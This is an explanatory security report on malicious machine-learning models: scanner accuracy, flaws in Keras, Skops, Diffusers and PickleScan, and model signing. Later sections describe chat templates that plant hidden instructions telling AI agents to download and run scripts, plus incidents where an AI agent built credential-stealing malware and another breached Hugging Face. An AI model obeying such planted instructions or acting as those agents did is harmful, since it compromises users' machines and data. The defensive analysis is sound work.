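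Fickling's F1 score was slightly below 0.161, which a tool would get by flagging every file without reading it. Trail of Bits, by contrast, reports that Fickling caught all of the malicious files in the company's own benchmark and passed 99 per cent of the safe ones. The two teams may have tested different checks, and Trail of Bits' benchmark was also fairly easy. Its engineers made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean models from Hugging Face, and they don't say whether they had also used those clean models to build the allowlist. Users need to know which of Fickling's checks a pipeline runs before they can rely on either result.

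ModelScan's false alarms in the DITTO test help settle the contradiction in the PickleBall paper. There were about 37 in total. ModelScan flagged all 21 harmless files in a group that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and none of the harmless files it could read in a much larger group that Hugging Face had not scanned. The only other harmless files in the test came from the PickleBall collection, so they must account for the remaining false alarms, about 16, which matches the number in the PickleBall paper's table.

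### How far to trust DITTO's result

DITTO had by far the best figures, but Qin and colleagues built both DITTO and the benchmark. They had already used 715 of the benchmark's 1,051 files to study the faults of existing scanners, and then designed DITTO to correct those faults. They included nine of the 92 malicious files because those files exposed a weakness in at least one rival scanner. The 21 "unsafe" files were certain to count against PickleScan, because Hugging Face uses PickleScan. The researchers describe these choices openly and none is improper, but a test by someone else on fresh files would be stronger evidence.

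DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model gives its verdicts. When Qin and colleagues replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, or 26 per cent, while its false alarms fell from seven to three. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that did no real harm, so some of the misses might be excusable. But anyone who changes the language model, or whose supplier changes it, would have to measure the error rates again.

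DITTO still produced 20 false alarms over three runs. In seven, the language model correctly described harmless behaviour but called the file malicious anyway. In the other 13, it had too little information to be sure the file was safe. A person reading the report could quickly overrule the seven contradictory verdicts but would have to investigate the rest.

### Hugging Face's scanners and what its labels mean

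Most people who download models never run a scanner and rely on the label beside the file. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file in a repository at each commit, using PickleScan and ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. Hugging Face acknowledges that ClamAV doesn't cover pickle exploits and warns that it maintains PickleScan's lists only on a best-effort basis.

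Outside companies supply more scanners, including Protect AI's commercial product, Guardian. Another comes from JFrog, which sells tools for securing the software that companies download. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* describes JFrog's scanner as an attempt to reduce false positives. In October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, announced that it would also connect its analysis to the hub.

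*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that the hub shows users the most severe label given by any of its scanners, which at the time were PickleScan, ClamAV and the scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. This rule reduces misses, because one scanner can catch what the others let through, but it also combines their false alarms. If two scanners each wrongly flagged a different 5 per cent of harmless files, 10 per cent of harmless files would be flagged in total.

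Several scanners may also share a weakness. VirusTotal said it was adding support for PickleScan and ModelScan, so some of its findings may come from tools that the hub or its partners already use. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788*, an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a single error that let malicious files past PickleScan, ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scan.

Qin and colleagues examined the operations in all 21 recent pickle files that the hub had labeled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most of the files were fine-tuned YOLO models with a harmless use of getattr.

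JFrog (2025) had reached a similar conclusion in March. It analysed every model on the hub that pickle scanning had marked "unsafe" and reported that more than 96 per cent were false positives. JFrog was announcing a rival scanner, so it had a reason to make the others look bad, but the two findings are compatible. If 4 per cent of "unsafe" files were malicious, a random sample of 21 would contain none about two times in five. JFrog also claims that its own product eliminates 96 per cent of existing false positives, which needs separate evidence.

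The "safe" label is harder to judge. Qin and colleagues did not inspect files labelled "safe" or "caution", so their study does not measure how much malware the hub's scanners missed. They did inspect 685 pickle files for which the hub had no valid result, about 7 per cent of the pickle files they found, and none was malicious. JFrog warns in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* that a model the hub marks as dangerous may be harmless and that a malicious one may be unmarked.

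Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that by 1 April 2025 Guardian had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. These totals cover other formats as well as pickle. The 51,700 models include an unknown number of harmless ones, because Protect AI deliberately flags the ability to run code whatever its purpose, arguing that attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That policy is reasonable for a bank that can tolerate rejecting harmless models. Protect AI also reports answering 226 million requests in 30 days, in about eight milliseconds each, but gives no error rates.

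### False alarms when malicious files are rare

Malicious files were far more common in both tests than they are likely to be on a model hub. They made up a quarter of the PickleBall collection and about one in 11 files in DITTO's benchmark. Nobody has a reliable figure for model hubs. As an example, suppose a company checks 100,000 pickle files and 10 of them are malicious.

With ModelScan's rates from the PickleBall test, the arithmetic is:

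- Malicious files flagged: 10 × (100% − 10.7%), or about 9.
- Harmless files flagged: 99,990 × 6.3%, or about 6,300.

Only one alarm in 700 would be genuine. If an analyst needed ten minutes to clear each false alarm, the company would spend more than 1,000 hours on them and still miss about one malicious file.

DITTO's rates are much better. With a false-positive rate of 0.7 per cent, it would flag about 700 harmless files, along with all 10 malicious ones if it misses none. The analyst's work would fall to about 117 hours, but only one alarm in 71 would be genuine. DITTO's F1 would drop from 0.966 to about 0.03, even though its error rates would be unchanged. F1 scores from test collections are therefore a poor guide to how a scanner will perform on a hub.

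The example assumes that DITTO's miss rate is zero because it missed none of 92 malicious files. Those files were not a random sample of the world's malicious models, and even if they had been, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

The conclusion also depends on the invented figure of 10 malicious files. If 100 of the 100,000 files were malicious, about one in 71 of ModelScan's alarms would be genuine, and about one in eight of DITTO's. Those rates might apply to someone who downloads files from unknown publishers. For a team that downloads only from well-known laboratories, the share of genuine alarms could be lower than in the original example.

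ModelScan gave no verdict on about a fifth of the files in DITTO's benchmark. At that rate, the company would also have to decide whether to reject, inspect or trust some 20,000 unread files. The real share may be lower, because Qin and colleagues deliberately included many files in the benchmark that Hugging Face had failed to scan.

To save time, the company could run ModelScan first and use DITTO only on the files it flags. At 4.2 seconds per file, DITTO would need about 117 hours to scan all 100,000 files on one machine, but about seven and a half hours for the 6,300 that ModelScan flags. The company would still miss any malicious file that ModelScan missed or could not read, and neither team measured how well the two tools work together.

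### Why scanners miss malicious files

Of the nine files that ModelScan missed in the PickleBall test, five used functions that were not on its denylist and three loaded their harmful part from elsewhere. In the ninth, the harmful operations came after the point where ModelScan stopped reading. An ordinary load would not have run that file's payload either, so the file was dangerous only in combination with another malicious file.

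Incomplete lists also account for many of the flaws that researchers have reported in the scanners. GitLab's advisory database describes one in PickleScan, fixed in version 1.0.3, as an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-3490* describes a worse flaw in PickleScan before version 1.0.4, whose list omitted a function through which an attacker could reach every function on the list. That flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.

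Fickling has had this problem too, despite its allowlist, because its general safety check also uses a list of dangerous modules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) reports that several high-risk modules were missing from that list. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55705* describes a separate bug that could make Fickling skip its allowlist check and then report that a file was probably safe. That was a flaw in the software rather than in the principle of permitting only known imports. Trail of Bits' figure of 100 per cent comes from its September 2025 benchmark, and these later flaws show that such a figure is a poor guide to how well the tool detects files made by someone who has studied it.

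A second cause of misses is that the scanner and the loading library may locate or read the pickle data differently. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (December 2025) described three flaws in PickleScan, two of which were of this type. In one, PickleScan and PyTorch used different rules to identify a file's type. In the other, PickleScan failed to scan archives containing an error that PyTorch ignores. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan* had earlier reported four flaws, including more cases in which PyTorch could open an archive that PickleScan failed to scan properly.

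The third flaw JFrog reported was in PickleScan's list, which marked a certain Python package as dangerous but some of its contents as only "suspicious". JFrog rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, the same as the other two. That seems high, since the user still gets a warning, although Hugging Face's users see so many warnings that they may well ignore it.

ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that PickleScan had not flagged, probably because their creators had packed them in an unusual archive format. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way.

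JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails. This would have stopped the archives that PickleScan could not finish scanning, but it would also reject harmless models whenever the scanner fails on them.

Harmful content that arrives later is harder to detect, because the scanned file itself may contain nothing harmful. JFrog found a model on Hugging Face with a "safe" label that downloaded and opened a second, malicious model as it loaded. Trail of Bits confirmed the weakness by uploading a test file that could fetch a replacement model from the internet, and the hub's scanners did not flag it. A scanner can flag the function that fetches the content if its developers anticipated that function, but it can't examine the content itself, which the attacker may change after the scan. Harmless models sometimes open further files too, as the two MeloTTS models did, so blocking the practice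 would break some of them.

### Repairs, and the argument over lists

JFrog reported the three flaws to PickleScan's maintainers on 29 June 2025, and they released a corrected version on 2 September. The US government's public record of one flaw, NVD's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025), appeared on 17 September, so users who updated promptly had the fix two weeks before anyone who learned of the flaw there. An update corrects only future scans, and Hugging Face starts a scan when somebody commits a change. A file that passed an older version could therefore keep its "safe" label until the hub scans it again.

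The repeated repairs have led to an argument about whether scanners should use denylists at all. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-456*, an advisory on a PickleScan flaw, suggests treating unknown functions as dangerous by default or changing to an allowlist. JFrog, which sells the work of a dedicated research team, accepts that a denylist can't anticipate every attack. But it argues that a strict allowlist slows developers down until they bypass it or switch it off, and that a denylist maintained by such a team is the better compromise.

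There is evidence for both positions. Flair's developers switched off PyTorch's allowlist, which is consistent with JFrog's argument, and Fickling's default settings flagged almost everything in the DITTO test. But the two restricted loaders in the PickleBall test stopped all 84 malicious files, including those that used functions missing from ModelScan's list. The allowlist is clearly the better choice for a team whose models load under PyTorch's default list, because the team gets that protection without having harmless models refused. The choice is harder for a team that depends on a library such as YOLOv11, for which even PickleBall blocked 36 of 51 harmless models.

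A perfect score against 84 known files doesn't rule out new attacks on restricted loading. Researchers still publish ways around pickle defences, as in *ShadowPickle* (2026).

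## Code and instructions outside the weights

Refusing pickle files closes the best-known route by which a downloaded model can run code. Many teams choose Safetensors instead, because the weights in a Safetensors file cannot run code. But people usually download a whole repository, which may also contain a description of the model's structure, Python files, a template for formatting conversations and instructions for the user. Loading a repository can therefore run code even if its weights are in Safetensors format.

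### What each format can hold

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Gabriele Digregorio and colleagues, Politecnico di Milano, September 2025) distinguishes formats that store a whole model from those that store only its weights. A weights-only file carries less risk, but the user must get the code for the model's structure separately, which brings the risk back if that code comes from the same untrusted source.

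| Format | What the file holds | What else could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Safetensors | Weights, which must fill the space the file declares for them | Other files in the repository |
| GGUF | Settings, usually a chat template, and weights | The template's instructions; a program hidden after the weights |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph of mathematical operations | Outside libraries that add new operations |
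| Keras | Weights and a JSON description of the model's layers | Python code inside a layer; functions that the description names |
| Skops | A JSON description of Python objects, with their data | Types of object that the user approves without understanding them |

GGUF is the usual format for running a language model on one's own computer. Düzgün (2026) reports in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that the start of the file records where each tensor begins and ends, and that programs such as llama.cpp read only those parts. Anyone can add a program after the last tensor, and the model will still load and answer normally. The Safetensors loader rejects files with leftover bytes like these.

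Weights can also hide a program. The 2021 paper EvilModel stored malware in the least significant digits of a model's weights. Weights cannot run code, so loading them doesn't run the malware, which other code has to extract first. But a file that is safe to load can still deliver the malware for an attack.

An ONNX file describes a graph, the series of operations that turns a model's input into its output, and permits only a limited set of operations. The documentation for scikit-learn, a popular library for traditional machine learning, calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing models. However, many scikit-learn models cannot be converted to ONNX, and the documentation recommends the format only for running trained models, since it is poorly suited to further training.

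The safety of a model stored as a graph depends on which operations the graph permits. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, stores models as graphs in its SavedModel format, and its developers warn against loading untrusted models. Zhu and colleagues showed in 2025 that ordinary TensorFlow operations can read files and send network messages while a model is in use.

XGBoost, a library for models built from decision trees, can store a model as a JSON file of numbers and settings, with no executable code, because all its models share one basic structure. Its documentation still recommends pickle to people who train a model together, because the JSON file leaves out some training settings.

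Keras and Skops are designed to store almost any model in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. JSON cannot run anything, but these libraries use it as instructions for building Python objects. The file names a class or function, and the library finds and uses it. A pickle file does much the same with its import and call operations, so Keras and Skops need the same kind of protection.

### Six flaws in settings presented as secure

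Keras, a library for building neural networks, has a safe mode that is on by default. It blocks Lambda layers, which are parts of a model that can contain arbitrary Python code. Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for scikit-learn models, lists any unfamiliar types in a file and won't load it until the user approves them.

Digregorio and colleagues studied the source code of Keras and Skops and found three previously unknown flaws in each. All six let an attacker run arbitrary code through a model file. Until then, the public vulnerability database had no entry for the current Keras format and only one for Skops. Given the new findings, there were probably so few entries because the code had received little scrutiny.

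Safe mode in Keras concentrated on Lambda layers, but a file could also present an ordinary Python function as a layer, and Keras would import and call it. Version 3.9 introduced an allowlist, mainly of Keras's own modules. Researchers then found functions inside Keras that a file could use to turn safe mode off. The developers blocked those functions and began checking the type of each object that a file imports.

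The remaining Keras flaw was easy to exploit because Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting when it opened a file in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team declined to fix this and told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". The Keras developers nevertheless extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

Two of the Skops flaws were mismatches between what Skops checked and what it used. In one, it checked an object's type but not which of the object's attributes the file specified. In the other, it checked a function's full name but used only part of it. The developers fixed both in version 0.12.0. The third flaw was in a tool that generates a model's documentation page. If the file was not a ZIP archive, the tool silently opened it with joblib, which relies on pickle. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to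 permit this explicitly.

These fixes protect only people who install them. After the release of Keras 3.9, the researchers found that several versions from 2023 were still downloaded more than most of the newer ones. They accept that this isn't rigorous evidence, but it suggests that many users still run versions without the fixes.

### How the hub's scanners judged the test files

Several weeks after the flaws became public, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded a working example of each to Hugging Face, with the company's permission and without disguising the files. They also uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, a harmful one, or no Lambda layer.

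| Test file | Protect AI | JFrog | Label shown to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras, function presented as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras, internal functions turn off safe mode | Suspicious | No verdict | None |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer in HDF5 | No verdict | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops, unchecked attribute | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops, partly used name | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
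| Skops, pickle opened through joblib | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmful Lambda layer in the current format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, harmless Lambda layer, either format | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras, no Lambda layer, either format | No issue | No issue | Safe |

The hub's other two scanners, PickleScan and ClamAV, flagged none of the files. PickleScan missed even the ordinary pickle because its name ended in ".skops". It recognised the same file when the researchers gave it an extension such as ".pkl".

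Of the six exploits, the hub labelled three unsafe and two safe, and gave one no label. The two "safe" labels are the most worrying result, because none of the scanners supported the Skops format. Protect AI's scanner reported "no issue" for files it had no rules to judge, and the hub displayed that result as "safe". It should have labelled the files as unchecked. The gap is also awkward for Hugging Face because Skops is its own secure format.

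Protect AI recognised the first Keras exploit after adding rules that cited that flaw as an example. Both companies' scanners seemed to react to the presence of a Lambda layer more than to its contents. Protect AI flagged the harmless layer and passed the harmful one in the same format. The sample is too small to give error rates, and both companies may have improved their scanners since, but an unsupported format will cause the same problem wherever a hub treats the absence of a warning as a pass.

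### How far users trust a "safe" setting

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people, without telling them that the subject was security, and analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Each respondent rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would feel running each of four short scripts that loaded a shared model. Two scripts used Keras, with safe mode on or off, and two used PyTorch, with the weights-only loader on or off.

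Turning on safe mode raised the average comfort rating from 4.5 to 7.8. The number of people worried about harmful code fell from 44 to eight, of whom four were security specialists and four were among the 44 respondents from other fields. PyTorch's weights-only setting raised comfort from 5.9 to 7.0 and cut the number worried from 28 to 13. Thirty-nine of the 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in scanners.

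Respondents were right to prefer the protected scripts, but they felt more comfortable with Keras's safe mode than with PyTorch's loader, although the evidence supports roughly the opposite. PyTorch's loader stopped every malicious file in the PickleBall test, while safe mode had three serious flaws. The word "safe" may explain some of the difference. Another explanation, from the researchers, is that PyTorch users have to supply the model's code separately and may see that as a risk of its own.

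The survey was small and its participants came through social media and personal contact, so the exact figures may not hold for machine-learning workers in general. It also measured how people felt about a script, which may differ from what they do at work.

### Python files in the repository

A publisher whose model has an unusual structure can include Python files that define that structure. Two Hugging Face libraries, Transformers for language models and Diffusers for image, video and audio models, can download and run those files. The trust_remote_code setting controls this. It is off by default, and the library should then refuse to run the publisher's code. Turning it on lets the publisher run any Python program on the user's machine, even if the weights are stored as Safetensors.

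In 2026, researchers at Zafran Labs found three ways to run code through Diffusers with the setting that allows custom code turned off. According to The Hacker News, Diffusers first downloaded a model's configuration and checked whether the model needed permission to run custom code. It then downloaded the rest of the repository and loaded it without repeating the check. Two of the flaws involved code that the check failed to recognise as custom. The third let the publisher change the repository between the two downloads, so that Diffusers checked one version and loaded another.

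Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. As in some of the PickleScan failures, the check covers something other than what runs. The most reliable remedy is to download the files once, then check and load that same copy.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released in early May 2026, fixed all three flaws, which affected people who loaded custom pipelines. The package had more than 8.1 million downloads in July. For anyone unable to update, the maintainers recommended loading only from audited sources and checking a downloaded repository for unexpected Python files before opening it. Pinning the download to an exact version of the repository should also prevent the publisher from switching files partway through, but it doesn't protect against code already in that version.

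An attack in November 2026 relied entirely on code outside the weights. JFrog described it in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, summarised in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). On 24 November a new account published what looked like a version of Llama, Meta's language model. Its configuration pointed to Python files that collected passwords and keys from the machine and uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built the model. The agent tested it fourteen seconds after publication and leaked its own OpenAI key and database password.

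The fake Llama model also contained the same harmful code in two pickle files, and its chat template included another attempt to run code. Current default settings would have stopped all of this. PyTorch's weights-only loader blocks the pickles, Transformers runs templates in a sandbox, and the Python files run only if trust_remote_code is enabled. But some servers process templates without a sandbox and would have been exposed.

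Five hours later the same account published a model that contained only the code, with no weights or pickle files. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A weights scanner would have had nothing to read, but a reviewer could have found the problem by opening the Python files, and a rule against remote code would have blocked the model without review. Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

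The stolen data went to Hugging Face, so a firewall that allows all traffic to the site would not have blocked the upload. ThreatRoundup recommends allowing servers that load models to download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### Scripts that users run themselves

The trust_remote_code setting has no effect on a script that a user runs by hand. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. By 7 May a copy under the name "Open-OSS" was the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) reports that the copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word but added instructions to download the repository and run a script.

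The script first imitated a normal model loader, with fake training output. It then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, which led a Windows computer to download a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other data. The attackers could change that command without touching the repository.

The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The account names support this, since 657 of the 667 accounts that liked the repository had names fitting one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of real victims is unknown. The inflated numbers still mattered because a high place in the trending list brings genuine visitors.

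A scanner restricted to model files would have missed this attack. An antivirus check of every file in the repository could also have missed the final program, which was stored elsewhere. The warning sign was in the script, which visibly downloaded a command and ran it. Checking the publisher's name would have been easier, since the real model was in OpenAI's own account (The Hacker News, 2026). Anyone who started from OpenAI's announcement would have reached it.

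HiddenLayer also found a nearly identical script in six repositories that another account uploaded on 24 April. The two versions of the script had different digital fingerprints but contacted the same web address. A denylist of known harmful files would have needed an entry for each version, while a single rule matching the address would have caught both.

### Dataset-loading scripts

Datasets can contain code too. A dataset-loading script is a Python file that fetches data and arranges it for training, and a library that supports such scripts runs the file when someone opens the dataset. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues monitored Hugging Face with a system called MalHug. According to Digregorio and colleagues, it found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts over three months.

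In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face itself, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026). The dataset's loading script and a template in its configuration let the intruder run code on one of the company's processing machines and reach several internal systems from there. Hugging Face has since blocked both methods. A company that automatically processes strangers' datasets faces the same risk. A tool that checks the data for errors won't reduce that risk if it runs after the loading script.

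### Chat templates

A language model receives a conversation as one piece of text, with markers that show which parts are instructions and which are the user's messages. A chat template is a small program that puts the conversation into this form before every reply. GGUF files usually contain the template, while Safetensors and PyTorch models keep it in a separate file. Most templates are written in a language called Jinja.

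An attacker can use a template to run code on the computer, as someone attempted with the fake Llama model. A properly restricted Jinja engine prevents this, but it does not prevent a template from adding instructions to the conversation, because templates normally add text. The user never sees the added instructions. The model receives them in the same form as legitimate instructions from the system's operator and may well obey them.

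Pillar Security demonstrated such hidden instructions in GGUF files in July 2025, and warned that a repository's web page could display a clean template while the download contained a different one. Fogel and colleagues (2026) then tested the attack on 18 models and four inference engines, the programs that run a trained model. According to Düzgün, some of their templates did nothing until a trigger phrase appeared, and some took over an AI agent's use of its tools. The attack looks to the user much like a backdoor in the weights, but searching the weights would find nothing because the attacker hasn't changed them.

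Malware scanners tend to miss these templates as well. According to Promptfoo's database of language model weaknesses, the template is valid Jinja and contains no malware. The entry lists llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang among the affected engines.

A person can read a template, but not billions of weights. Pillar Security counted more than 180,000 quantized models (compressed by storing their weights less precisely) on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 88 per cent were in GGUF, and only around 2,600 had distinct templates. At five minutes each, checking 2,600 templates would take a reviewer about 217 hours, and the hub could then limit its reviews to new ones. Comparing a template with the original publisher's would be faster. A difference would show the reviewer where to look, though it wouldn't prove an attack, since somebody may have corrected a mistake.

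Templates can also improve security. Pillar Security reports that a hardened template, which removes false markers from users' messages, raised the rate at which seven models refused hostile requests by an average of 12.5 per cent. The test also used a safety-oriented instruction, so it is unclear how much each contributed. A hardened template protects an honest publisher's model from hostile users but does not defend against a publisher who writes a hostile template.

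### Five malicious GGUF repositories

Düzgün's report describes poisoned templates in actual use. On 26 November 2026, as part of his security project Malspark, he scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones from two accounts, all using GGUF. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of GGUF repositories in the scan at 226,310, so about one in 45,000 was malicious by this count.

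Two of the repositories, from an account called Mir2k, contained, after the last tensor, a Windows program that would give an attacker remote control of the computer. The account later changed the chat templates so that the model would begin each reply with a command. If the user ran the command, it would extract and start the hidden program. The other three repositories had no such program, but their templates contained instructions, triggered by a common phrase, for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

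A scanner can detect the hidden program without recognising it by comparing the file's size with the point where its last tensor ends. This works better than searching for known malware, because Mir2k had compressed one of the programs and Düzgün reports that antivirus engines did not detect it. In the other three repositories, only the template would have revealed the attack. Düzgün publishes a free tool, gguf-radar, that makes both checks without running the model and can rebuild the file without the additions.

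The title of his report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but his evidence doesn't establish that many. The figure of 2,428 is a count of downloads, and one person may download a model several times. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to the two Mir2k models, and notes that copies downloaded before 26 November had the hidden program but not the template that would start it. Even with the later copies, the user had to run the command. The number of infected computers could be far below 2,428.

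The count of five repositories could also be too low. It comes from one researcher using his own tool, and nobody has measured how many malicious files that tool misses. For example, a template that caused a model to quietly recommend one company's products would be harder to recognise than one containing instructions for an agent to download a script.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) partially confirms Düzgün's findings. The German site found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. It also found a copy of one model on Ollama, another service for distributing models, with a digital fingerprint that exactly matched Düzgün's. The Ollama page was still online on 29 November and showed 173 downloads. The match confirms that the file he described was in circulation, but KIberblick did not analyse the file and so could not confirm what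 it does. Disabling a repository does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, so they have to find and check those themselves.

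## Signing models and recording where they came from

Any user can check a download by comparing digital fingerprints, as KIberblick did, but this works only if the reference fingerprint really comes from the publisher. Signing tools provide such a fingerprint, and other tools record how the publisher made the model.

### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one, so users can treat two files with the same hash as identical.

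A hash doesn't show who calculated it. An attacker who replaces a model on a hub could also replace the hash displayed beside it. A digital signature protects against this by using a pair of keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and makes the public key available to everyone. Signing software uses the private key and the hash to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the hash, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes.

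### OpenSSF Model Signing, step by step

A model is usually a folder of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format released in June 2025, covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) documents the free program that implements it. The process has five steps:

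1. The program calculates a hash for every file in the folder, or for each portion of a very large file.
2. It writes the files' names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, using either the publisher's own key or an identity confirmed by Sigstore.
4. If the publisher used Sigstore, it records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user runs the program to check the signature, hash the downloaded files again and compare the results with the manifest.

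The signature goes in a separate file, so the method works with any model format.

Sigstore lets publishers sign models without having to guard a private key for years. The publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links that identity to the signature. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model. An entry in Sigstore's log lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

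The log is append-only, so nobody can quietly remove an entry. A company that monitors the log for signatures made in its name can discover when a rogue insider has released a model as the company's own. The log doesn't prevent such a release, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so.

According to PyPI's *Model Signing*, the page for an earlier version of the program, signing and verifying a 14-gigabyte language model each took about two seconds on a machine with 48 virtual processors and about two minutes on a machine with two. The developers ran the test only once.

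### An altered byte, a poisoned model and a look-alike publisher

Suppose the mail provider from the first section signs its spam filter and publishes it on a hub. An attacker breaks into the hub and changes one byte of the weights. The file's hash no longer matches the manifest, so verification fails. The attacker could put the new hash in the manifest, but then the signature wouldn't match. To sign the new manifest as the provider, the attacker would need the provider's private key or access to its Sigstore identity.

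An attacker could more easily delete the signature, which works against any user who accepts unsigned models. The attacker could also alter the user's copy after verification. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends verifying a model immediately after download and ideally again just before loading it.

In the second case, the attacker poisons the training data before the provider trains the filter, and the provider signs the result without noticing. Verification passes because the file is exactly the one the provider released. Poisoned data can enter through infrastructure that is working properly, so Google (2025) overstated what signing guarantees when it announced version 1.0 of the signing program and wrote that users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Users still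 need the other kinds of tool, and the Coalition for Secure AI gives the example of a company that checks signatures and also bans pickle files.

An insider might also alter the weights between training and signing. The Coalition for Secure AI advises publishers to sign as soon as training ends and again at publication. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes signing models just before they go into the company's NGC catalogue. A signature made at that point would not reveal an earlier change.

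In the third case, the attacker opens an account with a name much like the provider's, uploads a poisoned filter and signs it with a Google account. The signature is valid and every hash matches. With Sigstore, the user has to enter the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirmed it. Verification fails if the user enters the real provider's identity, but passes if they copy the identity from the attacker's page.

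Users should therefore get the signer's identity from the publisher's own website. IBM, which signs its Granite language models, gives the exact email address in its instructions. A badge that says only "signed" is much less useful. NVIDIA's example badge appears on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. NVIDIA signed it as the publisher, so the signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA released. Users must still trust that NVIDIA obtained them from Meta unaltered.

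### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC since March 2025, and says this made NGC the first major hub to offer signed models. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google has integrated OMS into Kaggle, its model hub, but the details it gives are of a prototype, in which Kaggle signs each model during upload with the uploader's identity. Publishers would have almost nothing to do, but an account with a look-alike name would also get a valid signature, so users would still have to check the uploader's name.

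Hugging Face has long offered a different kind of signing, in which users sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) with a personal key. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid, which gives no protection if an attacker controls the site.

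The 0.21 per cent figure is old and doesn't count OMS signatures. No one appears to have published what share of models on any large public hub have an OMS signature, or how many users verify one.

Verification seems to be lagging behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that some producers sign their models, but that the companies running them still have to set up the checks by hand. Sigstore has built an add-on for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers. The add-on, introduced in Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes*, checks a model's signature before the program using the model starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that program for checking. Red Hat includes a version in one of its products.

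A company that refused every unsigned model would probably have to refuse most models on Hugging Face. A more practical rule is to keep a list of publishers known to sign their models and refuse unsigned files from those publishers. This would also block one of their models if an attacker had deleted its signature.

### Recording how a model was built

A signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show how the publisher made the model. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) has a standard record for this. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record includes:

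- the identity of the builder, the service that ran the build
- the build instructions and their parameters
- the environment variables, which are settings on the build machine
- the hashes of the dependencies, the outside components that went into the result

SLSA and OMS both use the in-toto statement format, which attaches claims to a file's name and hash. The build service can fill in and sign an SLSA record automatically.

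PyPI publishes a similar record for the signing program itself. The record identifies the source repository, the exact version of the code, the automated workflow that built the package and the event that started the workflow. Software can check that the package's hash matches the one in the record and that the repository and workflow are the expected ones.

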